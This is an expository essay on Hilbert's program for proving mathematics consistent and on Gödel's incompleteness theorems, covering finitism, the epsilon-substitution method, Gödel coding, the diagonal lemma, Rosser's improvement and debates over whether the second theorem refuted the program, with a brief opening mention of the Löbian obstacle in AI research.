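# Hilbert's program, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the origins of the Löbian obstacle

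## What did Hilbert want to prove, and with what means?

Hilbert's program was a plan for the foundations of mathematics that the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) put forward in the early 1920s and pursued at Göttingen with Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann and others. Hilbert wanted to write classical mathematics as a system of formulas and rules, and then to prove, by elementary reasoning about those formulas as finite strings of signs, that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 blocked the plan as most mathematicians understood it. The same limit came up in 2013, when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked how a machine that acts only on what it can prove could trust a successor that reasons the same way. They called the difficulty the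 Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

### Formal theories

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so checking it doesn't require understanding what the formulas mean.

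Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke for "the next number" (3 is 0′′′), symbols for addition and multiplication, the logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for all numbers" and "there is a number". Its axioms include the rules for calculating sums, t + 0 = t and t + s′ = (t + s)′, from which 1 + 1 = 2 follows in two steps: 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′. PA also has induction for every property that a formula can express: if 0 has the property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it.

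Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is much weaker. It has no quantifiers, so induction applies only to formulas without them. It has a sign for every function definable by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1. Multiplication, for example, is defined by 0 × m = 0 and (n + 1) × m = m + (n × m). A formula such as x + 1 = 1 + x expresses a claim about all numbers, because any numeral may replace x.

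Hilbert wanted such theories to be consistent, complete and decidable. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. PA with the extra axiom 0′ = 0 is inconsistent, because PA already proves 0′ ≠ 0. An inconsistent theory proves every formula, since the rules of logic derive any formula from a contradiction. A theory is complete if it proves, for each sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation. The bare axioms for "comes before" in a line are incomplete, because they do not settle whether there is a last member. The numbers from 1 to 10 satisfy them and have a last member, but the natural numbers also satisfy them and have none. A theory is decidable if a mechanical procedure determines, for every formula, whether the theory proves it. The logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" is decidable by truth tables. Whether logic with quantifiers is also decidable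 became a separate research problem in Göttingen.

### Russell's paradox, Brouwer and Weyl

Hilbert had wanted a consistency proof since the 1890s. By reading points as pairs of real numbers, he could show that geometry was consistent if analysis, the theory of the real numbers, was consistent. He saw no more basic theory to which he could reduce analysis in the same way, and in Paris in 1900 he put a direct proof of its consistency second on his list of 23 open problems.

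Two years later Bertrand Russell's paradox made the matter urgent. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic in a system that allowed this set, so his system was inconsistent. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026), a consistency proof was meant in 1900 to show that the real numbers exist, but by 1904 it had to show that the methods of set theory were usable at all.

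The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer drew a harsher conclusion. His school, intuitionism, held that it is meaningless to claim a mathematical object exists unless one can construct it. It also rejected the law of excluded middle for infinite totalities (the principle that either all numbers have a given property or some number lacks it). These restrictions would have forced mathematicians to give up much of analysis. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, sided with Brouwer in a 1921 paper and called the paradoxes symptoms of an "inner instability of the foundations".

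Hilbert replied in three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. He wanted to keep all of classical mathematics and prove it consistent by methods that Brouwer and Weyl could not dispute. He does not seem to have feared that it contained a contradiction. Franks (2005), in *David Hilbert's Naturalism*, points to passages in the talks where Hilbert writes that all mathematical experience supports consistency, and argues that he wanted mathematics not to depend on any philosophical position. That reading explains why he was so strict about the methods a proof could use. A consistency proof that used infinite sets would have been easy to find, but it would not have persuaded anyone who doubted such sets.

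### The finitary standpoint

Hilbert permitted only what he called finitary reasoning, which deals with concrete finite objects and never assumes a completed infinite totality. The fullest account is his 1925 lecture in Münster, published as *On the infinite* (Hilbert, 1926). The objects are rows of strokes, 1, 11, 111 and so on. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that 11 followed by 111 is the same row as 111 followed by 11, which one can see directly. One can determine whether such statements are true by inspection or calculation, and ordinary logic holds for them without restriction.

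Hilbert accepted the claim that a number with some property exists, as long as the claim limited the search to finitely many numbers. His example used the largest prime then known, a number p of 39 digits. By Euclid's theorem, there is a new prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, because no number from 2 to p divides p! + 1, so its prime factors are all larger than p. This statement abbreviates a long but finite list of alternatives, that p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1. The statement "there is a prime larger than p" sets no upper limit, so its list of alternatives is infinite. Hilbert held that such a statement has no finitary meaning on its own.

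Hilbert read a general statement, such as a + 1 = 1 + a for every numeral a, as a hypothetical judgment that whenever someone gives a numeral, the equation holds for it. He could not read it as an infinite list of equations joined by "and", because nobody can survey such a list. One cannot deny the hypothetical judgment in finitary terms, because the denial asserts that a counterexample exists somewhere among infinitely many numbers. Hilbert therefore conceded to Brouwer that excluded middle fails for such statements within finitary mathematics.

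A universal arithmetical statement (technically, a Π⁰₁ sentence) states that every natural number has some property that can be checked by calculation. Consistency takes this form, since it means that no finite sequence of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) stresses that Hilbert meant this literally, as a claim only about finite derivations that someone could write out. So the statement Hilbert wanted to prove was finitary, although the theories it concerned were not.

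Hilbert gave examples of the methods he allowed, including recursion and induction over statements that one can check, but he never listed them all. Logicians usually formalize these methods as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), though they still dispute whether finitary reasoning includes more or less than PRA.

Hilbert treated the rest of mathematics as an addition to the finitary part. Formulas that correspond to checkable statements are called real, and those with unrestricted quantifiers are called ideal. From the finitary standpoint, ideal formulas are strings that obey rules and have no meaning of their own. Hilbert compared them to the square root of −1, which keeps the laws of algebra simple, and to the points at infinity that let geometers say that any two lines in a plane meet. Ideal statements keep the laws of logic simple in the same way. They may be added on the one condition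 that they produce no contradiction among the real statements.

### Why consistency would be enough

In 1925 Weyl asked why anyone should believe a theorem merely because the system it came from was consistent. He wrote that what Hilbert wanted to secure might be only "the bloodless ghost of analysis". Hilbert answered in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927), a second Hamburg lecture, using Fermat's last theorem as his example. The general form of his answer is as follows.

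1. Let T be a formal theory that includes elementary calculation, and suppose T proves that every number has the property P, where P is checkable.
2. Suppose the statement is false. Then some particular numeral n lacks P.
3. A finite calculation shows that n lacks P. T can reproduce every step of the calculation, so T proves that n lacks P.
4. T also proves that n has P, by putting n into the general statement.
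5. T is therefore inconsistent. If T is consistent, there is no such n, and the general statement is true.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A theory with an axiom about infinite sets might still prove that the formula always gives a prime. If that theory also proves basic arithmetic facts such as 41 × 41 = 1681, it proves a contradiction.

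The argument uses excluded middle only for "n has P or n lacks P", which a calculation settles. Given a finitary proof that T is consistent, the whole argument is finitary. It then turns any proof in T of a universal arithmetical statement into a finitary proof of the same statement, however much the original proof relies on the infinite. A stronger theory is called conservative over a weaker one for a class of statements if the weaker theory can prove every statement in that class that the stronger one proves. With such a consistency proof, mathematicians could use all of analysis to prove universal statements about whole numbers, knowing that finitary proofs also existed.

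The guarantee has limits. T may be consistent even if it proves that some number has a property that no number has, because no single calculation would expose the error. Consistency also does not make the ideal statements true. It is uncertain how far Hilbert aimed for conservativeness. Zach finds in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that Hilbert never clearly made it an aim for general statements, and that later logicians, above all Georg Kreisel, read it back into the program.

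Henri Poincaré had raised a different objection as early as 1906. A proof that no derivation leads to a contradiction has to cover derivations of every length, so it uses induction, which is one of the principles it is meant to justify. Hilbert answered that there are two kinds of induction. The weaker kind consists of building up and taking apart a concrete numeral or proof; the stronger is a formal axiom that applies to every formula, including those that quantify over all numbers. Using the weaker kind to justify the stronger is not circular. But this answer works only if the weaker kind is enough for the consistency proof, which in 1927 was hoped but not shown.

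### Removing the infinite from a proof

Hilbert planned to proceed in stages from the simplest logic up to set theory, proving consistency at each stage. Zach (2001), in *The Practice of Finitism*, traces the plan through the Göttingen lecture notes. The first arithmetical system, in the summer of 1920, had four axioms and was too weak to prove a = a. Hilbert and Bernays developed the epsilon-substitution method to deal with quantifiers.

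For any formula A(x) they add a term ε<sub>x</sub>A(x), which stands for a number with the property A if there is one, and for any number at all if there is none. "There is an x with A(x)" becomes A(ε<sub>x</sub>A(x)). "All x have A" becomes A(ε<sub>x</sub>¬A(x)), because ε<sub>x</sub>¬A(x) is a counterexample if there is one, so if it has A, every number does. Two kinds of axiom govern the new terms. Axioms of the form A(t) → A(ε<sub>x</sub>A(x)) ensure that ε<sub>x</sub>A(x) has the property A if any term t does. Axioms of the form A(t) → ε<sub>x</sub>A(x) < t′ ensure that it is the least such number, which takes the place of induction.

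Suppose a proof of the false formula 0 ≠ 0 contains a single ε-term. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, describes a procedure for finding a number to replace the term. For example, let A(x) be "5 < x × x", write ε for the term, and let the proof use the axioms A(4) → A(ε) and A(3) → ε < 4. The procedure first replaces ε with 0 throughout the proof. The axiom A(4) → A(ε) then becomes "if 5 < 16 then 5 < 0", which is false. It can be false only if A(4) is true, so there must be a witness no larger than 4. The squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the least witness is 3. Replacing ε with 3 throughout the proof makes both axioms true.

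| Number put for ε | A(4) → A(ε) | A(3) → ε < 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | if 5 < 16 then 5 < 0: false | if 5 < 9 then 0 < 4: true |
| 4 | if 5 < 16 then 5 < 16: true | if 5 < 9 then 4 < 4: false |
| 3 | if 5 < 16 then 5 < 9: true | if 5 < 9 then 3 < 4: true |

(The number 4 is also a witness, but it fails the second axiom, so the search has to start from the smallest number.) After the replacement, and with numerals in place of any free variables, the proof starts from true statements about particular numbers. Modus ponens leads from true statements only to true ones, so the last line would have to be true. But the last line is 0 ≠ 0, which is false, so no such proof can exist. This argument uses only calculation.

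Actual proofs contain many ε-terms, often one inside another, and correcting the value of one can invalidate the values of others. In ε<sub>y</sub>B(y, ε<sub>x</sub>A(x)), for example, correcting the inner value from 0 to 3 changes the property that the outer value has to satisfy from B(y, 0) to B(y, 3), so an earlier guess for the outer term may no longer work. Even when two terms are separate, correcting one can make an axiom for the other false. The procedure then has to backtrack and drop values it had already found. Each step is a finite calculation, but a consistency proof also needs an argument that the steps come to an end for every possible derivation. Zach notes that simply counting the remaining ε-terms does not provide this argument, because their number can increase along the way.

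### Göttingen, Bologna and Königsberg, 1924–1930

In his 1924 dissertation, Ackermann tried to carry out this plan for a version of analysis. Hilbert praised the dissertation in a letter of recommendation for using only "primitive and finite inference methods", but its proof was wrong. John von Neumann, then visiting Göttingen, gave a corrected proof in 1925, but for a system without the induction axiom, which gives PA most of its strength. Ackermann devised a new substitution procedure, which he and Bernays believed covered all of first-order arithmetic.

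Hilbert thought the problem was nearly solved. In *Probleme der Grundlegung der Mathematik*, his address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in September 1928, he announced that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory. For analysis, he said, only an elementary finiteness theorem was missing, in effect a proof that the substitutions stop. He was wrong even about number theory, because Ackermann had covered only a fragment of it. According to Murawski (2004), Hilbert realized this only after Gödel's paper had appeared.

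In the Bologna address, Hilbert also posed completeness as an open problem. He asked for a proof that the axioms of number theory become contradictory if one adds any formula of the theory that they do not prove. He expected the axioms to be complete, and closed by telling the congress that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know"). The motto came from the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had declared in 1872 that some questions about nature would never be answered.

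Brouwer observed in 1927, correctly, that without a consistency proof formalism had secured nothing by its own standards. Hilbert still had no such proof when, in the months after the Bologna congress, he forced Brouwer off the editorial board of *Mathematische Annalen*, Germany's leading mathematical journal. According to Glasman, this ended Brouwer's public career.

On 8 September 1930 Hilbert spoke in Königsberg to the Association of German Natural Scientists and Medical Doctors, the society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed in 1872. A radio station broadcast four minutes of the speech, and *Hilbert's 1930 Radio Address* (Smith 2004) gives the text with a translation. Hilbert ended with "We must know. We shall know." Gödel, a twenty-four-year-old logician from Vienna, had spoken at a smaller conference on the theory of knowledge in the exact sciences, which had closed in the same city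 the day before.

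## What do Gödel's two theorems say, and how are they proved?

In the summer of 1930, as a contribution to Hilbert's program, Gödel tried to reduce the consistency of analysis to the consistency of number theory. To do this he needed to define, in the language of number theory, which sentences of that language are true. He later recalled, in an account quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), discovering that no such definition exists, because it would produce something like the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). But number theory can define provability in a given theory, because checking a proof only involves comparing finite strings of signs. So the true sentences and the provable sentences cannot be the same, and a theory that proves no falsehoods must leave some true sentence unproved.

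Gödel told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about his first incompleteness theorem in Vienna on 26 August 1930, and mentioned it on 7 September at the round table that closed the Königsberg conference. According to Formica (2011), John von Neumann was the only mathematician there who took up the remark, and he spoke to Gödel privately. Von Neumann asked whether one could construct an undecidable sentence in number theory itself. *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’* (Zach) explains that Gödel was then representing formulas as sequences of numbers, which required a richer language. Franzén also notes that the proof did not yet apply to PA. By November Gödel had simplified the proof and found a second theorem. He published both theorems in January 1931, in a paper translated into English as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of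 Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (Gödel, 1962).

### The two theorems and their conditions

To refute a sentence is to prove its negation. With a later improvement to the first theorem, the two theorems are:

- First incompleteness theorem: if T is a consistent formal theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, then there is a sentence in the language of T that T neither proves nor refutes.
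- Second incompleteness theorem: if T is a consistent formal theory that contains PRA, then T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence saying that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, which govern "the next number", addition and multiplication, and it has no induction. The standard proofs of the second theorem need a stronger theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives something like PRA as the minimum. PA satisfies both conditions, and so does the usual set theory, because one can translate arithmetic into the language of sets.

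The first theorem does not hold for arithmetic without multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable. Its language can express that the sum of two odd numbers is even, but no formula in it defines the prime numbers. A theory with both operations can also be complete and decidable, as Alfred Tarski showed for the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. No formula in that theory defines the whole numbers, so one cannot translate Robinson arithmetic into it.

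The theorem also fails if no machine can check the axioms. Suppose we take as axioms all the sentences of arithmetic that are true of the natural numbers. The resulting theory is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic, and is complete, because every sentence or its negation is true. But it is not a formal theory, because no procedure determines whether a given sentence is an axiom. Tarski proved this, as Müller-Stach (2026) notes in *The Code of Mathematics*. It also follows from the first theorem, because if a machine could recognize the true sentences, the theorem would apply to this theory and make it incomplete, contradicting its completeness.

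An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is complete but useless. (In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a system of his own. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.)

Adding the undecided sentence to PA as a new axiom does not make the theory complete. The enlarged theory still satisfies the theorem's conditions, so it has an undecided sentence of its own. The same is true after adding infinitely many axioms, as long as a machine can check whether a sentence is an axiom and the theory stays consistent.

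### Coding formulas and proofs as numbers

PA's formulas refer only to numbers, so Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Many coding schemes work. A common one assigns the number 1 to the sign "0", 2 to "1", 5 to "=" and 9 to "¬" ("not"). To code a string of signs, we raise the first prime, 2, to the number of the first sign, the second prime, 3, to the number of the second sign, and so on, and then multiply the results.

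| Formula | Product | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ | 2,430 |
| 0 = 1 | 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² | 12,150 |
| ¬ 0 = 1 | 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7² | 235,200,000 |

Every number has only one factorization into primes, so we can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a list of formulas, and we code it the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. If 0 = 0 is an axiom, its one-line proof has the code 2²⁴³⁰, a number with 732 digits. The size of the codes does not matter, because the argument only needs them to exist.

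Properties of formulas now correspond to properties of numbers. For example, a formula begins with "¬" exactly when its code is divisible by 2⁹ but not by 2¹⁰. Gödel defined 45 functions and relations of this kind, each from earlier ones by simple recursion. The last is the relation Prf(x, y), which holds when x codes a proof of the formula that y codes.

PA has signs for only two operations, addition and multiplication, so Gödel still had to express powers and lists with these. He used the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about remainders. For example, dividing 50 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders 2, 0 and 1. The divisors are 1 plus successive multiples of 2 (1 + 2, 1 + 4 and 1 + 6), so the pair 50 and 2 encodes the list 2, 0, 1. Gödel showed that every finite list has a pair that encodes it in this way. He could therefore write the undecided sentence in the language of ordinary arithmetic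 alone, which answered von Neumann's question.

Whether Prf holds between two particular numbers can be calculated, and Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to carry out the calculation. If n codes a proof of A, then T proves that it does, and if n does not, then T proves that it does not.

The provability predicate applied to A, written □A, is the sentence "there is a number x that codes a proof of A". If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because a calculation in T can check the particular proof. But if T does not prove A, it does not follow that T proves ¬□A. Establishing that no proof exists requires ruling out infinitely many numbers, which no single calculation can do.

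### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma provides sentences that refer to their own codes. Let B(x) be any formula with one free variable. Then there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ B(the code of D).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* bases the proof on one mechanical operation, putting a numeral in place of a variable. In the coding scheme above, the variable x has the number 11, so the formula x = 0 has the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,488,320. Putting that number in place of x gives the (false) sentence 2,488,320 = 0, which applies the formula to its own code. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by applying the formula with code n to n. The proof of the lemma then has three steps.

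1. Let E(x) be the formula "s(x) has the property B". T can express this, because s is computable.
2. Let k be the code of E(x), and let D be the sentence E(k). So D says that s(k) has the property B.
3. By definition, s(k) is the code of the sentence we get by applying the formula with code k to k. That formula is E(x), so the sentence is E(k), which is D. Therefore D is true exactly when its own code has the property B, and T can carry out this argument.

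The philosopher W. V. Quine used the same device in English to produce a paradox without the words "this sentence". A version for provability is: "is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation. The sentence describes how to construct a sentence, and following the description produces the original sentence itself.

Gödel proved the lemma only for provability, and Carnap stated the general form in 1934. Taking "is not provable in T" as the property B gives a sentence G for which T proves

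G ↔ ¬□G.

The lemma shows only that T proves G equivalent to a sentence expressing that G is unprovable. It does not show that the two sentences have the same meaning, although people often describe G as saying of itself that it is unprovable. Gödel explained in a footnote why the construction isn't circular. The sentence states that a particular formula, described by a construction, is unprovable, and this formula turns out only afterwards to be the sentence itself.

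### Both halves of the first theorem

The first half of the proof shows that T does not prove G if T is consistent. Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and T proves that it does, so T proves □G. But T also proves G → ¬□G, so it proves ¬□G and is inconsistent.

This shows that G is true if T is consistent, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G, and we have just seen that none does. G is therefore a true universal arithmetical statement that T does not prove. Other theories can prove G, trivially if they have it as an axiom.

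The second half, that T does not refute G, requires more than consistency. Suppose T is consistent and proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, "some number codes a proof of G". By the first half, no number does, so T also proves of each particular number (0, 1, 2, and so on) that it does not code a proof of G. These statements cannot all be true of the natural numbers, but T can still be consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them.

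Gödel excluded the case by assuming that T is ω-consistent (omega-consistent), which is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property P for which it proves "some number has P" and also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks P. An ω-consistent theory cannot refute G. A special case of this assumption, 1-consistency, is enough for the proof. It means in effect that T proves no false statement of the form "some number has P", where P can be checked by calculation.

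ω-consistency is a stronger assumption than consistency, because some consistent theories are not ω-consistent. If PA is consistent, then PA with the extra axiom ¬G is consistent too, since otherwise PA would prove G. But this extended theory is not ω-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of G and also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. Gödel's completeness theorem, which he had proved in his 1929 dissertation, implies that every consistent theory is true in some structure, so some structure satisfies all the axioms of PA and makes G false. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by additional "infinite" elements, one of which satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of G".

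### Rosser's improvement

In 1936 Rosser proved the first theorem assuming only that T is consistent, using a different sentence. He called a sentence provable, in a modified sense, if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that is equivalent in T to "R is not provable in the modified sense", that is, to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code".

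Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let n be the code of the proof. Because T is consistent, no number smaller than n codes a proof of ¬R. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than n, so T can prove this case by case. T therefore proves that R is provable in the modified sense, and so proves ¬R. This contradicts the consistency of T.

Suppose T is consistent and proves ¬R, and let m be the code of this proof. No number up to m codes a proof of R, and T can prove this too. So T proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than m, and therefore that ¬R has a proof with a smaller code, namely m. That is what R says, so T proves R, and again we have a contradiction. Rosser replaced Gödel's infinite list of cases with a finite one by comparing the sizes of the codes.

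### The second theorem

On 20 November 1930 von Neumann wrote to Gödel that he had used Gödel's methods to obtain a remarkable result, "that the consistency of mathematics is unprovable". Gödel had found the same result, and the journal had received his paper three days earlier. Formica notes that von Neumann's proof and Gödel's reply are both lost, although the 20 November letter contains a sketch of the argument.

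The idea is to carry out the first half of the first theorem's proof inside T. That half shows that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. It uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings, so T should be able to prove a formal version of it. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, treats this formalization as the essential part of the proof. The formalization depends on three properties of the provability predicate, called the derivability conditions, which Martin Löb put in their standard form in 1955.

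| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves A, then T proves □A | T proves that its theorems are provable |
| D2 | T proves □A → □□A | T proves the formal version of D1 |
| D3 | T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | T proves that its provable sentences are closed under modus ponens |

Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Under the coding scheme above, it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which has code 12,150.

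1. T proves G → ¬□G, by the choice of G.
2. By D1, T proves □(G → ¬□G). By D3, it then proves □G → □¬□G.
3. By D2, T proves □G → □□G.
4. So T proves that if G is provable, then both □G and its negation are provable. Logic derives 0 = 1 from such a pair, and D1 and D3 allow T to prove that this derivation exists. T therefore proves □G → □(0 = 1).
5. Turning this around, T proves Con(T) → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, T proves Con(T) → G.
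6. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G. By the first theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

The converse, G → Con(T), is also provable in T, because a contradiction would make everything provable, including G. So G, which looks like a trick sentence, is equivalent in T to Con(T), the statement that Hilbert wanted to prove.

Whether the second theorem holds depends on how provability is expressed. In a consistent theory T, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense and in the ordinary sense, yet T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Let m be the code of a proof of ¬ 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above m fails Rosser's condition, and T can rule out the codes up to m one by one. This does not contradict the second theorem, because Rosser's predicate does not satisfy all three derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did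 the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert’s Program?* makes a point that goes back to Bernays and Solomon Feferman. PA is incomplete whatever G means, but the claim that PA cannot prove its own consistency is correct only if the unprovable sentence expresses consistency. In 1960 Feferman showed that, for theories that extend PA, the second theorem holds whenever the formula that picks out the axioms has a simple existential form, which in effect says that a mechanical search would find the axiom.

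Gödel only outlined the proof of the second theorem. He promised the details in a second part of the paper, but turned to set theory and never wrote it. Bernays studied the paper in January 1931 and saw the difficulty for Hilbert's program at once. If Ackermann's consistency proof had been correct and PA could formalize it, PA would have been inconsistent. Zach reports that von Neumann soon found a counterexample to Ackermann's substitution procedure. The first detailed proof of the second theorem appeared in 1939 in the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, most of which Bernays wrote. The proof takes up about seventy pages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, serious opposition to Gödel's conclusions among working logicians ended after that.

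### Two common misreadings

The second theorem is that *if* PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA). This is not evidence that PA is inconsistent, although some readers take it as a reason to doubt arithmetic. It also does not rule out a convincing proof of consistency by other means. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, the rules of logic preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false, so PA does not prove 0 = 1. This argument can be formalized in set theory. It is not finitary, but most mathematicians accept it.

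Contrary to the other misreading, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would not have been reassuring. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency, as Gödel mentions in a parenthesis when he states the theorem. So even before 1931, such a proof would not have distinguished a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. After 1931 it would have been alarming, because the second theorem implies that any theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

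A consistent theory can also wrongly prove its own inconsistency. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA gives another consistent theory. This new theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and since it contains all the axioms of PA, it also proves that it is itself inconsistent. Gödel pointed out at the end of his paper that there are consistent theories of this sort.

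## Did the second theorem refute Hilbert's program?

Most logicians think so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* reports. For PA, their argument is as follows.

1. Hilbert wanted a finitary proof that PA is consistent.
2. PA can reproduce every finitary proof.
3. If PA reproduced a finitary proof of its own consistency, the result would be a proof of Con(PA).
4. If PA is consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA).
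5. So if PA is consistent, no finitary proof shows that it is.

The conclusion extends to set theory and every other theory that contains PA, because a consistency proof for the larger theory would also establish the consistency of PA. Nobody disputes step 4, which is Gödel's theorem. Critics ask whether finitary reasoning might go beyond PA (step 2) and whether Con(PA) is the right formal version of consistency (step 3).

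### How far finitary reasoning goes

Gödel did not accept step 2 at first. He wrote in his 1931 paper that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because "there might conceivably be finite proofs which cannot be stated in P", the system he was studying. According to Dan Willard's *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), von Neumann argued with Gödel about this in the early 1930s, and by the middle of the decade, after learning of Alan Turing's work on computation, Gödel accepted that the theorem had broad consequences. He may never have been fully convinced. The logician Gerald Sacks recalled Gödel telling him decades later that the program was "very much alive and even more interesting than it initially was". Hilbert never conceded. In his 1934 preface to *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, he wrote that Gödel's result only forced one to use the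 finitary standpoint more sharply.

Neither of them gave an example of a finitary proof that PA cannot reproduce. Two later accounts of "finitary" suggest that no such proof exists. The philosopher William Tait argued in 1981 that finitary reasoning is exactly the reasoning that PRA formalizes. Anyone who understands finite sequences also understands how to repeat an operation once for each member of a sequence, and definitions by primitive recursion need nothing more. Tait argued that going further would require treating functions, which are infinite, as completed objects.

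Hilbert's school probably wanted more than this. Saul Kripke (2021), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, points out that Ackermann's 1924 dissertation already went beyond PRA by using induction along an ordinal. An ordinal is a number for a position in a well-ordered sequence, which may continue past all finite positions. Kreisel proposed a wider reading of "finitary" that allows induction along any ordinal below a particular infinite one, ε₀, but not along ε₀ itself.

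PA proves induction along each ordinal below ε₀, so step 2 holds on Kreisel's reading as well as on Tait's. The step fails only if finitary reasoning includes something stronger, such as the induction up to ε₀ that Gerhard Gentzen used in 1936 to prove PA consistent.

### Other formulas for consistency

In 1960 Feferman found a formula that picks out exactly the axioms of PA, and for which PA proves the corresponding consistency sentence. PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies one for each formula. List them in a fixed order, and call the nth axiom admissible if the first n axioms are consistent together. If PA is consistent, every axiom is admissible. PA can prove that the admissible axioms are consistent, by considering two cases:

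- Suppose that for every n the first n axioms are consistent. Then the whole list is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.
- Suppose that for some n the first n axioms are inconsistent, and take the smallest such n. Then the admissible axioms are the ones before the nth, and these are consistent.

This doesn't contradict the second theorem, which applies only when a mechanical search can confirm that something is an axiom. No such search can confirm that an axiom is admissible in Feferman's sense.

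Changing the definition of provability has the same effect, as Rosser's version has already shown. Harald Grobner (2026) gives a cruder example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. A sentence is provable* if it is provable and is not 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 is trivially not provable*.

The usual reply is that such sentences do not express what Hilbert wanted to know. Suppose someone inserts 0 = 1 into the list of PA's axioms as axiom 100. The list is now inconsistent, but PA still proves that the admissible axioms are consistent, because the definition excludes every axiom from number 100 on. To learn from Feferman's sentence that PA is consistent, we would first have to know that all of PA's axioms are admissible, which amounts to knowing that PA is consistent.

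The philosopher Michael Detlefsen nevertheless used such cases to defend Hilbert. He asked why a formula must satisfy the derivability conditions to express provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, he especially doubted the condition that T proves □A → □□A. If that condition is optional, Hilbert could have used Rosser's version of PA, in which a proof counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of the negation. This version never proves both a sentence and its negation, and it has the same theorems as PA if PA is consistent. The mathematician Timothy Chow objected in a 2019 mailing-list thread, *Provability of Consistency*, that Detlefsen had not identified anything wrong with the usual Con(PA).

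Rosser's version also does not support Hilbert's answer to Weyl, that a consistent theory proves only true universal arithmetical statements. That answer needs modus ponens to derive a contradiction from a general statement and a calculation that gives a counterexample to it. If PA were inconsistent, Rosser's version could accept both the general statement and the calculation, because neither is the negation of the other.

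### Two arguments that do not use Con(PA)

Kreisel and the American logician Craig Smoryński held that the first theorem is enough to refute the program. Suppose that finitary reasoning is what PRA formalizes, and let G be the Gödel sentence of PRA. PRA does not prove G, but PA does, because PA proves that PRA is consistent. So PA proves a universal arithmetical statement that has no finitary proof. But a finitary consistency proof for PA would turn PA's proof of G into a finitary one, by Hilbert's own reasoning in 1927. So there can be no such consistency proof. (On Kreisel's wider reading of "finitary", the argument still works against set theory, which proves the Gödel sentence of PA.)

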